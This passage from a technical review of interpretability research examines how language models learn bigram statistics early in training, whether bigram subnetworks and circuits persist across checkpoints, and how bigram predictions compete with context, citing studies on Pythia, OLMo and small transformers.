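The agreement study also gives some indirect support to the idea of reuse. When Yao and colleagues replaced the output of the first MLP layer at the subject with its average, surprisal at the correct verb rose by about 0.82 nats. Doing the same to the sixth MLP layer changed almost nothing. They suggest that the first MLP layer may construct information about the subject's number (singular or plural), which later parts of the circuit carry to the verb. If so, the layer with the largest share of the bigram subnetwork also supplies a grammatical circuit.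 But this experiment used the finished model, so it can't show whether the layer took on that role after learning bigrams.

Tigges and colleagues found that not all circuits shrink steadily during training. They tracked circuits for four tasks in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, measuring circuit size in whole attention heads and MLP layers. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Some circuits stayed about the same size and others fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern by model or task.

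Li and Subramani measured a different quantity, which they call "reuse", in ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. For each example of a task, they found the most important 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. Reuse is the share of that set made up of components that are important in at least 95% of the task's examples. It was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and most of the later fall came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, it was between 19 and 26% on the task of working out which of two people receives something.

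A model may thus come to use different parts for different examples of the same task, and a single circuit would then describe its behaviour less well. For most of that run, however, OLMo's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was close to chance, so there was little successful behaviour to explain with a circuit.

The method also affects what a circuit looks like. Li and Subramani used two ways of scoring components in their five main models and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of components that two sets share divided by the number in either:

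$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity of two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number of distinct components in either, so two circuits of 100 components that share 50 have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task had an average similarity of only 0.23. Circuits that the same method found for different tasks were more similar, averaging 0.56 for one method and about 0.38 for the other. So when one circuit grows and another shrinks, the reason may be the method used to find them rather than what the model learned.

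OLMo's training was about 13 times as long as Pythia's, so much of the change in OLMo's circuits may have come after 300 billion tokens, where Pythia's training ends. We can't tell from Pythia whether the decline of bigram subnetworks levels off after that point or continues in models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Whether the same weights persist

At each checkpoint they examined after early training, Chang and Bergen found a small subnetwork that predicts bigrams well. Their searches don't show whether it consists of the same weights each time. The subnetworks at steps 4,000 and 143,000 could share most of their weights or almost none, and the overlap would not affect either value of r.

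The missing test is a measurement of how much masks from different checkpoints overlap. Two random sets of 1.4 million weights from Pythia 1B's 805 million would share about 2,400, or 0.17% of each set. Since the searches select disproportionately from the first MLP layer, the expected overlap should be calculated separately for each part of each layer, as Chang and Bergen did when they compared bigram subnetworks with optimal ones. Running the search twice on the same checkpoint with different training data would also help. Suppose two masks from step 143,000 shared 60% of their weights, and masks from steps 4,000 and 143,000 shared 55%. Most of the difference between checkpoints would then come from the search itself, and the measured persistence would be close to the most the method could show.

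Yao and colleagues did report overlaps for the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B. The last column below gives the number of neurons each row's set shares with the previous row's set, out of the number in the smaller set.

| Training step | Neurons in the set | Shared with the previous set |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 of 42 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 of 21 |
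| 50,000 | 41 | 20 of 21 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 of 31 |

Most of the neurons that remain were there from early on. Chang and Bergen have not shown persistence in this stronger sense for bigrams. The distinction matters because a model can keep an ability while the neurons involved change. In one copy of Pythia 410M, the set at the subject position had 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end of training, with none in common. The training loss had spiked in between, around step 83,000, but the model could still make verbs agree with their subjects.

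The attention heads that carried information about grammatical number to the verb changed during training, even in normal runs. In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer did this at first, and a head two layers earlier gradually took over most of this role. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes on the task of choosing between two people. One head in Pythia 160M began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to perform well. To see whether the algorithm had changed, they measured how much each step of the circuit depended on the kinds of heads that performed it at the end of training. These measures stayed fairly stable from the time the circuit formed, so the researchers concluded that the algorithm had persisted while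 the heads carrying it out changed.

A bigram mechanism could also persist that way, with different weights converting current to next tokens similarly. The concentration in the first MLP layer at every checkpoint fits this idea but is weak evidence because it also appears in random weights. Chang and Bergen report the first layer's turn from current to next tokens only for finished models. Measuring it at each checkpoint, in both the full model and the bigram subnetwork, would be a better test.

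Overlap can also depend on where researchers draw the boundary of a circuit. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour settles while the neurons responsible for it keep changing. It contrasts its own set of 7,373 neurons, taken from a ranking with no sharp drop to mark a cutoff, with the few dozen agreement neurons that mostly persist. Bigram subnetworks have over a million weights, and many may be only slightly more useful than those left out. A subnetwork could therefore have a stable core even if its less useful weights change between checkpoints. Comparing masks at several sparsity levels would reveal such a core, and Chang and Bergen's five penalties already provide masks of different sizes at every checkpoint.

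## Why small transformers learn bigrams first

In a transformer with only one or two layers, researchers can work out what each weight matrix does and watch it change during training. Experiments on these models suggest that bigrams come first because a single matrix can store their probabilities and improve predictions from the first training step. Using earlier tokens takes several matrices, and some of them learn nothing useful until others work. The experiments only hint at why bigram predictions take more weights to reproduce late in training.

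### Stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. The model can therefore use the current token to predict the next one only through the direct path from embedding to unembedding, or through attention heads that attend to their own position.

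At successive checkpoints, they compared the model's predictions in real text with a bigram table counted from the training data. Their bigram score is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$B = -\sum_{j} P(j \mid i)\,\log p_{\text{model}}(j \mid \text{context})$$

Here $P(j \mid i)$ is the bigram probability of token $j$ after the current token $i$. Averaged over 5,000 positions, the score reached its minimum near step 900. That minimum was only 0.3 nats above the entropy of the bigram distribution, the lowest value the score can take.

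Before step 900, the model hardly used word order. It gets information about position from a vector added to each token's embedding, and setting those vectors to zero made almost no difference to its loss. After step 900, the model began to use the position vectors and learn longer patterns.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the bigram table |
| 900–6,500 | The model starts using position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
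| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and predictions late in a text improve relative to early ones |
| 17,000–50,000 | No further major change found |

The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so the model has to build many words from pieces. In the first stage it got better at pairs such as "des" and "ire", and in the second at longer sequences such as "P", "y", "th", "on". By step 17,000 it had become better at completing the name "Dursley" once the name had appeared in the text. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this one training run passes through stages that resemble finished models with zero, one and two layers.

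Each stage ends where the estimated local learning coefficient, λ, briefly levels off. λ measures how complex a solution is, and it is low if there are many ways to change the weights slightly without changing the loss. The bigram score was not used to decide where stages end. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds.

The theory behind λ offers one reason for simple solutions to come first. In Bayesian inference from $n$ samples, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

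$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss. Suppose a solution that uses context has a loss 0.01 lower than the bigram solution, but a λ that is higher by 10. The bigram solution is then favoured until there are about 9,100 samples. However, training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and how closely the two correspond is an open question. λ also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories don't account for such decreases.

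A second experiment suggests that the order is not specific to language. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on sequences of number pairs. Each sequence used a different linear rule to connect inputs and outputs, and the model had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. Without those pairs, the best guess for any input is zero, because the rules vary symmetrically around zero. The model's predictions first shrank towards zero, and the model learned to use the earlier pairs only later. In both experiments, the model first learned the best prediction it could make from the current token alone.

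In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model. For each head, they estimated how small random changes to its weights affect the loss on individual tokens. If changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make a particular token less likely, the head probably helps predict that token. This gives each token in its context 16 numbers, one per head.

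At step 900, a single axis explained 98.8% of the variation in these measurements, and different kinds of tokens were still mixed. By step 17,500, repeated sequences had separated from the rest, which matches when the induction heads formed. The model also learned to distinguish spaces by how many spaces came before them. The overall pattern was similar in four training runs. It fits the idea that the heads had barely specialised when the model's outputs were closest to bigram predictions, though the measurements don't cover the embeddings, which may have held much of the bigram information.

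### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation, based on how gradient descent stores associations in a matrix. Their formula for writing a bigram table into a feed-forward matrix is a case of a more general one:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\; v_j\, u_i^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix built from an input vector $u_i$ and an output vector $v_j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of their association. Multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns the output vectors associated with it, weighted by strength, plus some noise from the other terms. The noise is small because two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.09 in 128 dimensions, the number used in most of these experiments.

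Gradient descent produces matrices of this kind automatically. If the embeddings and unembeddings are fixed and $W$ has to predict the next token from the current one, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_i\!\left[\big(\hat p(k \mid i) - P(k \mid i)\big)\; v_k\, u_i^{\top}\right]$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and the average runs over current tokens $i$. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 after "of" when the bigram probability is 0.6. Each step then strengthens the association from "of" to "the" in proportion to the gap of 0.5 and to how often "of" occurs. When the gap closes, the association stops growing. The loss is also convex in $W$, so there are no poor local minima where training could get stuck.

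Bietti and colleagues tested how this kind of learning competes with learning from context, using their mixture of fixed bigrams and pairs that change from one 256-character sequence to the next. The fixed bigrams came from a small Shakespeare corpus, and each changing pair began with one of a few "trigger" characters. To track what each matrix learned, they used a simplified two-layer transformer with random embeddings and unembeddings frozen throughout training.

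The induction head depends on three trainable matrices. Two direct attention, one in each of the two layers, and the third, an output matrix, turns the token that followed the trigger into a prediction. Bietti and colleagues trained only these matrices and froze some of them for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its associations. The output matrix could learn without them because the correct character was certain to occur somewhere in the text, which provided a weak signal even when attention was spread evenly over the whole sequence.

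Once the output matrix works, the second attention layer gets a useful gradient from attending to the right place. The first attention layer then benefits from supplying the information that the second layer uses. Bietti and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each of the three matrices, in this order, is enough to produce an induction head.

When everything was trained together, the loss on ordinary bigrams dropped quickly, while the induction head took longer to form. This would be expected if bigrams need one matrix and copying from context needs three that depend on each other. The induction head formed more slowly when there were fewer triggers or when the triggers were rare characters.

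*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* analyses a two-layer transformer built from associative memories. The model scores each candidate token by adding a term from attention to the prompt to the log of the token's bigram probability in the corpus. It can therefore learn to copy from the prompt without giving up its bigrams.

### How a simple solution can delay a better one

Edelman and colleagues found that a simple solution can also delay the learning of a better one. Their transformers, which had to count bigrams within each sequence, first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted each symbol by how often it had occurred in the sequence so far. The loss stayed near the level of this unigram solution for a long time before dropping quickly to the level reached by predicting from the sequence's bigram counts.

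Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram stage helps or hinders bigram learning by varying how informative the symbol frequencies were. With two symbols, for example, frequencies are useless if each symbol changes to the other with the same probability, because both are then equally common in the long run. Transformers trained on sequences with little or no unigram information learned bigrams much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This suggests that the unigram stage hinders learning but doesn't prove it, since changing the transition probabilities may have made the bigrams easier to learn.

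Part of the reason may be that the two layers learn at different times. Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which one set of numbers determines how far back the first layer attends, and a matrix determines which symbols the second layer matches. Bigrams require the first layer to attend to the previous token and the second to match identical symbols, whereas for unigrams the first layer attends to the current token and the second treats all symbols alike.

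The first gradient step moves the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but it mostly pushes the first layer towards attending to the current position, which is the unigram solution. Attending one token back gets the strongest push only at the second step, when the second layer is partly correct. So if the second layer changes slowly, the first keeps getting misleading gradients. In practice, however, the stripped-down model spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so this calculation doesn't fully explain the transformers' long plateau.

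The same kind of progression appeared when each symbol depended on the two before it. A transformer with three heads per layer went through unigram and bigram plateaus before learning trigrams. Models with only one head per layer never did better than bigrams.

### Why solutions with less context have almost no gradient

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains mathematically why training can stall at these points. The paper constructs a two-layer transformer that predicts by counting n-grams in the prompt. The first layer has n−1 heads. The first head fetches the previous token, the second fetches the token before that, and so on. The second layer then finds earlier places in the prompt where the same tokens occurred and averages the tokens that followed.

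Switching off the heads that fetch the more distant tokens turns the model into a shorter n-gram predictor. For example, a trigram solution with its second head switched off is a bigram solution. Because the complex solution contains the simple one, a model can move from simple to complex by adding heads, without rebuilding the existing circuit.

To see why the gradient nearly vanishes at the simple solution, consider how the loss changes with any one weight θ:

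$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_w \big(p_\theta(w) - p(w \mid \text{context})\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(w)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The first factor is the error in the model's probability for token $w$. The second is how strongly that log-probability responds to the weight.

Suppose "b" follows "a" 90% of the time when the token before "a" is "x" and 30% of the time when it is "y", and both cases are equally common. A bigram solution predicts the average, 60%, in both cases, which is 30 points too low after "x a" and 30 points too high after "y a". If adjusting a weight changes the prediction by the same amount in both cases, the two errors cancel and the gradient for that weight is zero.

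To improve, the model has to distinguish "x" from "y". But the head that would fetch this token outputs zero, and the second-layer weights that would read its output are also zero. A small change to either one has no effect while the other is zero, just as a small change in $a$ doesn't change the product $ab$ when $b$ is zero.

Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient at these solutions goes to zero as the sequences become infinitely long and the weights infinitely large. In shorter sequences, the counts are noisy and the errors don't cancel exactly, so Varre and colleagues call the solutions "near-stationary". A near-stationary point need not be a minimum. The curvature of the loss or random variation in the training data can eventually move the model away, but the theorem doesn't give a time for this.

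They also trained a model of this type on sequences of 32 tokens, with five possible symbols and two heads in the first layer. Both heads started by attending evenly to all earlier tokens. During the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then one switched to the token before that, and the model began predicting trigrams. The trained model used both heads to attend to the previous token at the bigram stage, which allowed one to switch later, whereas the basic construction leaves the second head switched off at that stage.

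These results concern statistics that a model counts within a prompt, so they support the persistence of corpus bigrams only by analogy. They show that a longer n-gram predictor can contain a shorter one, but not that a language model keeps its stored bigram table when it learns to use context.

The cancellation argument applies to any model trained to predict the next token, including one that has learned corpus bigrams. The gradient would vanish for such a model if its predictions matched the bigram table and each weight's effect on them depended only on the current token. In ordinary training, though, attention heads start with random weights that already pass on some information about earlier tokens. Weights that act on this information can get a useful gradient, so a language model need not stall for long when it reaches bigrams.

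### Local patterns in a tree-structured grammar

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied an artificial language. Its rules stay the same throughout training, so a model can store the language's local statistics in its weights, as it can with corpus bigrams. The grammar starts from one symbol and replaces each symbol with two or three others. After three rounds, this gives a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The model has to predict the last token from all the others.

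The last token may be the end of a group of two or a group of three, and the model can't tell which from the preceding two tokens. Parley calculated the average loss of the best prediction from those two tokens as approximately

$$\ln(vf) + (1 - f)\ln 2$$

where $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $f$ is the fraction of possible groups that the grammar allows. With 8 tokens and $f$ = 1/4, this comes to 1.21 nats, compared with 2.08 for uniform guessing. Early in training, the loss of the transformers settled close to this value. It approached 0.69 nats once they could recognise the preceding group of three, which shows that the last group has three tokens as well. Later drops in the loss came as the models learned to infer the higher levels of the tree.

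Parley also trained linear probes to predict the last token from each layer's activations. Early in training, these predictions stopped improving after the first few layers. Later, the middle layers encoded the upper levels of the tree, and the second half of the network used this information to refine the prediction. The early reliance on the first few layers resembles the pattern in full-size models, where bigram subnetworks are concentrated in the first layer. However, the early stage combines bigrams with trigrams.

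The transformer may also learn local patterns first because they are statistically stronger. Under the grammar, the last token is more strongly correlated with its neighbours than with distant parts of the sentence, and stronger correlations take fewer examples to detect. Local patterns would therefore come first even if the transformer could use all of its layers equally well from the start.

### Direct weights from tokens to outputs

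Stored bigrams may be hard to find in the weights, even in a one-layer model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has no normalisation, so its scores are exact sums of contributions, including those from the direct path's table of current and next tokens.

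The largest weight in this table from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is a side effect of compression. The table has 16.8 million entries, but the two matrices that produce it contain only 2.1 million numbers, so some entries get values that serve no purpose.

Such a weight does little harm because contributions from attention and the MLP layer keep the probability of "utions" very low. Turner and colleagues measure how much a direct weight $w$ to token $j$ affects the predictions by

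$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 when the weight's source token is the current token and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the model's probability for $j$. If $p_j$ is almost zero whenever "IN" is the current token, even a very large weight has hardly any effect. By this measure, the weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from "IN". Those point to plausible upper-case continuations, led by "T" and "E".

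When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", no single path gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, attention "ely" and the MLP layer "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score. So the direct path contributes to reasonable bigram predictions but is not itself a bigram table, unlike the same path in a transformer with no layers. Removing a model's layers also removes whatever was cancelling the direct path's unwanted weights, which helps explain why full-size models predict bigrams poorly when researchers keep only their embeddings and unembeddings.

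Turner and colleagues analysed only the final checkpoint, after fairly brief training on about 98 million tokens, so their results can't show when the direct weights formed or whether unwanted weights become more common as a model learns more.

### Hints of late weakening

These models explain the order of learning better than they explain the later decline of bigram subnetworks. If anything, the idealised constructions suggest that bigrams should stay unchanged. In Varre and colleagues' construction, the longer n-gram solution contains the shorter one intact. In a transformer made of associative memories, the log bigram probability remains a separate term in the score.

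The model that Bietti and colleagues actually trained behaved a little differently. Its feed-forward matrix alone quickly got better at reproducing the corpus bigram table, but got slightly worse later in training. By then, the matrix was also receiving the induction head's output, and they suggest that it may have begun using this output to select between the corpus bigram and the pair seen earlier in the sequence.

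This is close to Chang and Bergen's suggestion that later training reuses bigram weights for more nuanced predictions. Changes in the embeddings could explain the decline of bigram subnetworks in Pythia, but they can't explain the deterioration in this model, because its embeddings were frozen. However, the deterioration was slight. The measurement also covers one entire matrix, so it doesn't show that reproducing the bigram table equally well would have taken more weights.

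In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar displacement in the heads of the two-layer language model. For each head, they estimated λ on ordinary text and again on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can capture only simpler patterns. The two estimates were similar early in training and began to diverge around step 6,500. They interpret this as a relative loss of information about simple patterns while heads in different layers began to combine to capture more complex ones. The simple patterns include combinations of three tokens as well as bigrams, and the estimates leave out the embeddings, so the result is only indirect evidence about bigrams.

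A more direct test would be to search for bigram subnetworks at successive checkpoints of a small model with frozen embeddings. If later checkpoints still required more weights to reach the same accuracy, the cause would have to be in the layers.

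## When the bigram answer and the context disagree

The last word of "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" makes "the" a likely next word, but the rest of the sentence suggests "Mary". Such sentences are more revealing than ordinary text because researchers can disable part of the model and see which answer becomes more likely. In these experiments, the bigram answer usually still contributes to the prediction. What the model learns later either outweighs that contribution or determines when it applies.

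### A recall task with a competing answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a small transformer on data in which the bigram answer and the context disagree. They started from Bietti and colleagues' mixture of fixed bigrams and changing pairs, with a single trigger character. Half the time, the trigger is followed by the correct answer, a character chosen at random for each sequence. The other half of the time, it is followed by a noise token, which is the same in every sequence. Each 256-token sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

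The model has two layers, each with attention and an MLP, and its embeddings are frozen at random values. It can store the noise token as an ordinary corpus bigram, but it has to look earlier in the sequence for the correct answer.

After training, the model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as it should on this data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98, so that layer had been supplying the noise. The second attention layer supplied the correct answer, having learned to attend to places where the correct answer followed the trigger and to ignore places where noise did.

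Removing the MLP layer improves the model only if the noise is unwanted. On data like the training data, the lowest possible average surprisal after the trigger is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 leaves at most 0.02 for the noise token, so its average surprisal is at least

$$\tfrac12(-\ln 0.98) + \tfrac12(-\ln 0.02) \approx 1.97 \text{ nats}$$

The bigram in the MLP layer was half of a correct prediction.

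### Why the MLP layer learns the noise first

The model began predicting the noise token with high probability within very few steps, and only later learned to find the correct answer. To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one feed-forward matrix and one attention layer, all starting from zero. They calculated how far a single gradient step raises the noise token's score above the highest score of any other token:

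$$\text{feed-forward: } \eta_f\,\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } \approx \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of noise after the trigger, $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a vocabulary of 50,000 and both learning rates set to 1, the feed-forward matrix contributes 0.5 and attention contributes 0.00001.

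The difference arises because the two parts receive different inputs. The feed-forward matrix receives the last token, which is the trigger in every sequence, so every training example strengthens the same association. Attention starts by averaging evenly over the whole sequence, which includes about $N$ different tokens. If their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the average has a squared length of $N \times 1/N^2$, or $1/N$. An association stored with this average as its input is weaker by the same factor when the model retrieves it.

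These values hold on average, and a finite sample adds random error. For the feed-forward matrix, the error after $m$ sequences is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln N / m}$, so the number of sequences needed grows very slowly with the vocabulary. The bound for attention includes a term of order $\ln N / m$, which needs roughly $N$ sequences, ignoring the logarithm, to fall below a signal of order $1/N$. Raising attention's learning rate doesn't help, because it magnifies the error along with the signal. Because the theorem gives only upper limits on the error, it proves that about $N$ sequences are enough for attention to learn the noise token, but not that fewer would fail.

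A second theorem assumes unlimited data and a feed-forward matrix that has already learned the noise. One further step then makes attention favour positions just after a trigger and, among those, the correct answer over the noise token. This matches the attention pattern in the trained two-layer model. A model trained without noise attended to every token that followed a trigger, and became selective only when Chen and colleagues continued training it on noisy data.

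### "Madrid is located in"

To look for a similar division in Pythia 1B, Chen and colleagues used a method called LASER, which Sharma and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column and a row:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each singular value $s_k$ measures the size of one piece. LASER keeps only the largest pieces. Sharma and colleagues found that it could improve answers to reasoning questions, mainly when they applied it to MLP matrices in fairly deep layers. On many datasets, the best setting kept less than a fifth of the pieces.

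For the prompt "Madrid is located in", truncating MLP weights changed Pythia 1B's five most likely next tokens as follows:

| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Because of softmax, the difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

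$$\text{score}(\text{Spain}) - \text{score}(\text{the}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Spain})}{P(\text{the})}$$

This difference is ln(0.079/0.499), or −1.84, in the full model and ln(0.300/0.027), or 2.41, after truncation. Truncation raises it by 4.25 nats, which multiplies the odds of "Spain" against "the" by about 70. Contributions from different parts of the model add up in the scores, so the discarded pieces had lowered the score of "Spain" relative to "the" by 4.25 nats, counting their effects on later layers. The rest of the model put "Spain" ahead by only 2.41 nats, so "the" scored higher in the full model.

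Truncation also raised the probability of "Spain" by more than the weakening of "the" and "a" can explain. If it had lowered only those two tokens' scores, every other token's probability would have grown by the same factor. The two tokens held 56.8% of the probability before truncation and 2.9% after it, so the factor would have been 0.971/0.432, or 2.25, and "Spain" would have reached 0.18 instead of 0.30. LASER selects pieces by size, not function, and some of the discarded ones must have affected "Spain" in other ways.

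The full model could name the country even though it predicted "the" first. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", while the truncated model continued it with "Spain". With the longer prompt "Madrid is located in the country of", the full model predicted "Spain".

The pieces LASER discards are not the same as the bigram subnetwork. That subnetwork lies mostly in the first MLP layer, and removing it leaves a model unable to write sentences, whereas LASER usually works best in deeper layers and leaves the text fluent. In deeper layers, attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into the residual stream, so an MLP layer that promotes "the" may be responding to the whole phrase "is located in" and not only to "in". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a distributional association could extend to n-grams.

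The division between attention and MLP layers isn't absolute either. When Chen and colleagues trained their small model without MLP layers, attention's value matrix learned both the noise and the correct answers. It stored the noise in the piece with the smallest non-zero singular value, which truncation removes first. This may help explain how discarding small pieces can remove a generic answer and leave a specific one. However, they proved this result only for a simplified model with two possible answers.

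### The conflict during training, and on harder problems

Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 1B through training on 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John. From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model's top prediction was always "the". The probability of the correct name began to grow after step 500, and after step 2,000 the model preferred that name to both "the" and the other name. Truncation began to help only after that. At step 14,000, it raised the ratio of the correct name to "the" from 2.3 to 12.3, a shift of about 1.7 nats, and the ratio of "Spain" to "the" for the Madrid prompt from 0.16 to 11.3. These ratios match the table above, which therefore probably describes the model a tenth of the way through training.

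This order is consistent with how full models drift away from bigrams in the first few thousand steps. But the early preference for "the" is weaker evidence of a bigram, because word frequency alone would also produce it.

Chen and colleagues also tested LASER on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after truncation.

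| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt all three when it had four or eight. The gains were small except for Phi-3 with one example. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove misleading distributional associations. If so, a longer prompt may already outweigh those associations, so truncation would only remove other information that the model needs. The scores alone can't confirm this because they don't show which wrong answers truncation corrected.

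### N-grams that apply only in German

A model can also resolve a conflict by applying a bigram rule only in certain contexts. The token "die" is an article in German and usually a verb in English, so different words follow it in the two languages. A bigram table averages over both. A model that can detect the language can keep the German continuations and use them only in German text.

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found rules of this kind in Pythia 70M. One neuron in layer 3 is active on German text and inactive on English. It directly raises the scores of common German tokens, which is a unigram effect. It also affects neurons in later layers, which recognise and continue German n-grams only while the German neuron is active.

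A threshold is enough to produce this behaviour. If a later neuron receives 1 from the n-gram's tokens and 1 from the German neuron, and fires only when the total exceeds 1.5, neither input can activate it alone.

Quirke and colleagues fixed the German neuron's activity at its average for English text to measure how much the model depended on it. In the finished model, this raised the loss on German text by over 10%. On 189 selected three-token sequences, it more than doubled the loss, mostly through its effect on the later neurons. They tested each sequence after a string of random common German tokens, so the preceding text gave little information except the language.

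The model learned to recognise German and to complete most of the sequences long before it connected the two abilities. It learned both around checkpoint 10 (step 512 if the count starts with the untrained model), when disabling the German neuron hardly affected the completions. The completions began to depend noticeably on the neuron only around checkpoint 30, and this dependence grew for the rest of training. Quirke and colleagues call the result a "second-order circuit", meaning one made of circuits that already existed.

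The completions hardly improved as this dependence grew, so it isn't clear why the model connected the parts. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the German neuron reduces interference. Many n-grams have to share neurons, so unrelated English text might partly activate a German continuation unless something blocks it.

A similar process could explain why bigram subnetworks need more weights late in training. If a neuron that once responded to the current token alone comes to require a second signal, a subnetwork that keeps the neuron must also supply that signal or replace the neuron's contribution. However, Quirke and colleagues studied trigrams in one small model and chose them because they depended strongly on the German neuron, so their results don't show how common such dependence is among bigrams.

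### Misleading bigrams and grammar errors

Context doesn't always overrule a bigram when it should. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained an OPT model on 100 million words and tested it throughout training on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical categories. For each category, they compared the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average surprisal) on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They averaged this comparison over the first 30% of checkpoints and separately over the last 30%.

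In 34 categories, the model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods. In nine it went from wrong to right, and in none did it go from right to wrong. In the remaining 24 it was wrong in both periods, though it got one of these, a test of agreement between verbs and irregular plurals, right by the last five checkpoints.

Manna and colleagues propose a "Bigram Hypothesis" to explain the lasting errors. They suggest that if bigrams strongly favour the wrong sentence early in training, when the model behaves roughly like a bigram model, it learns to prefer that sentence, and later evidence is too weak to reverse the preference.

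Their main example compares "Patrick is irritating to talk to", which is grammatical, with "Patrick is about to talk to", which lacks an object at the end. In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. "To" is about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about", which offsets only a little of this gap. Bigrams therefore make the ungrammatical sentence about 649/3, or 216, times as probable, a difference of 5.4 nats. A model gets this pair right only if it penalises the missing object by more than 5.4 nats. As with "the" and "Spain", context can favour the right answer but too weakly to outweigh the bigrams.

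Manna and colleagues read the sentences to judge whether bigrams could explain each result. Of the 24 categories with lasting errors, they set aside five where the model hardly distinguished the two kinds of sentence and five with odd or poorly matched sentences. They judged that the bigram hypothesis fitted 12 of the other 14, including one they explained tentatively by trigrams, and all 30 usable categories that the model got right from the start.

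Both failures involve reflexive pronouns. In one category, the model preferred sentences like "Tom said that Anna helped himself" to sentences like "Tom said that Anna helped him", although ordinary pronouns are far more frequent than reflexives, which should favour the correct one. In the other category, it preferred sentences like "Anna says that Tom helped herself", where the reflexive matches the distant subject instead of the near one. Adjacent words don't explain that error, which seems to involve a link across several words.

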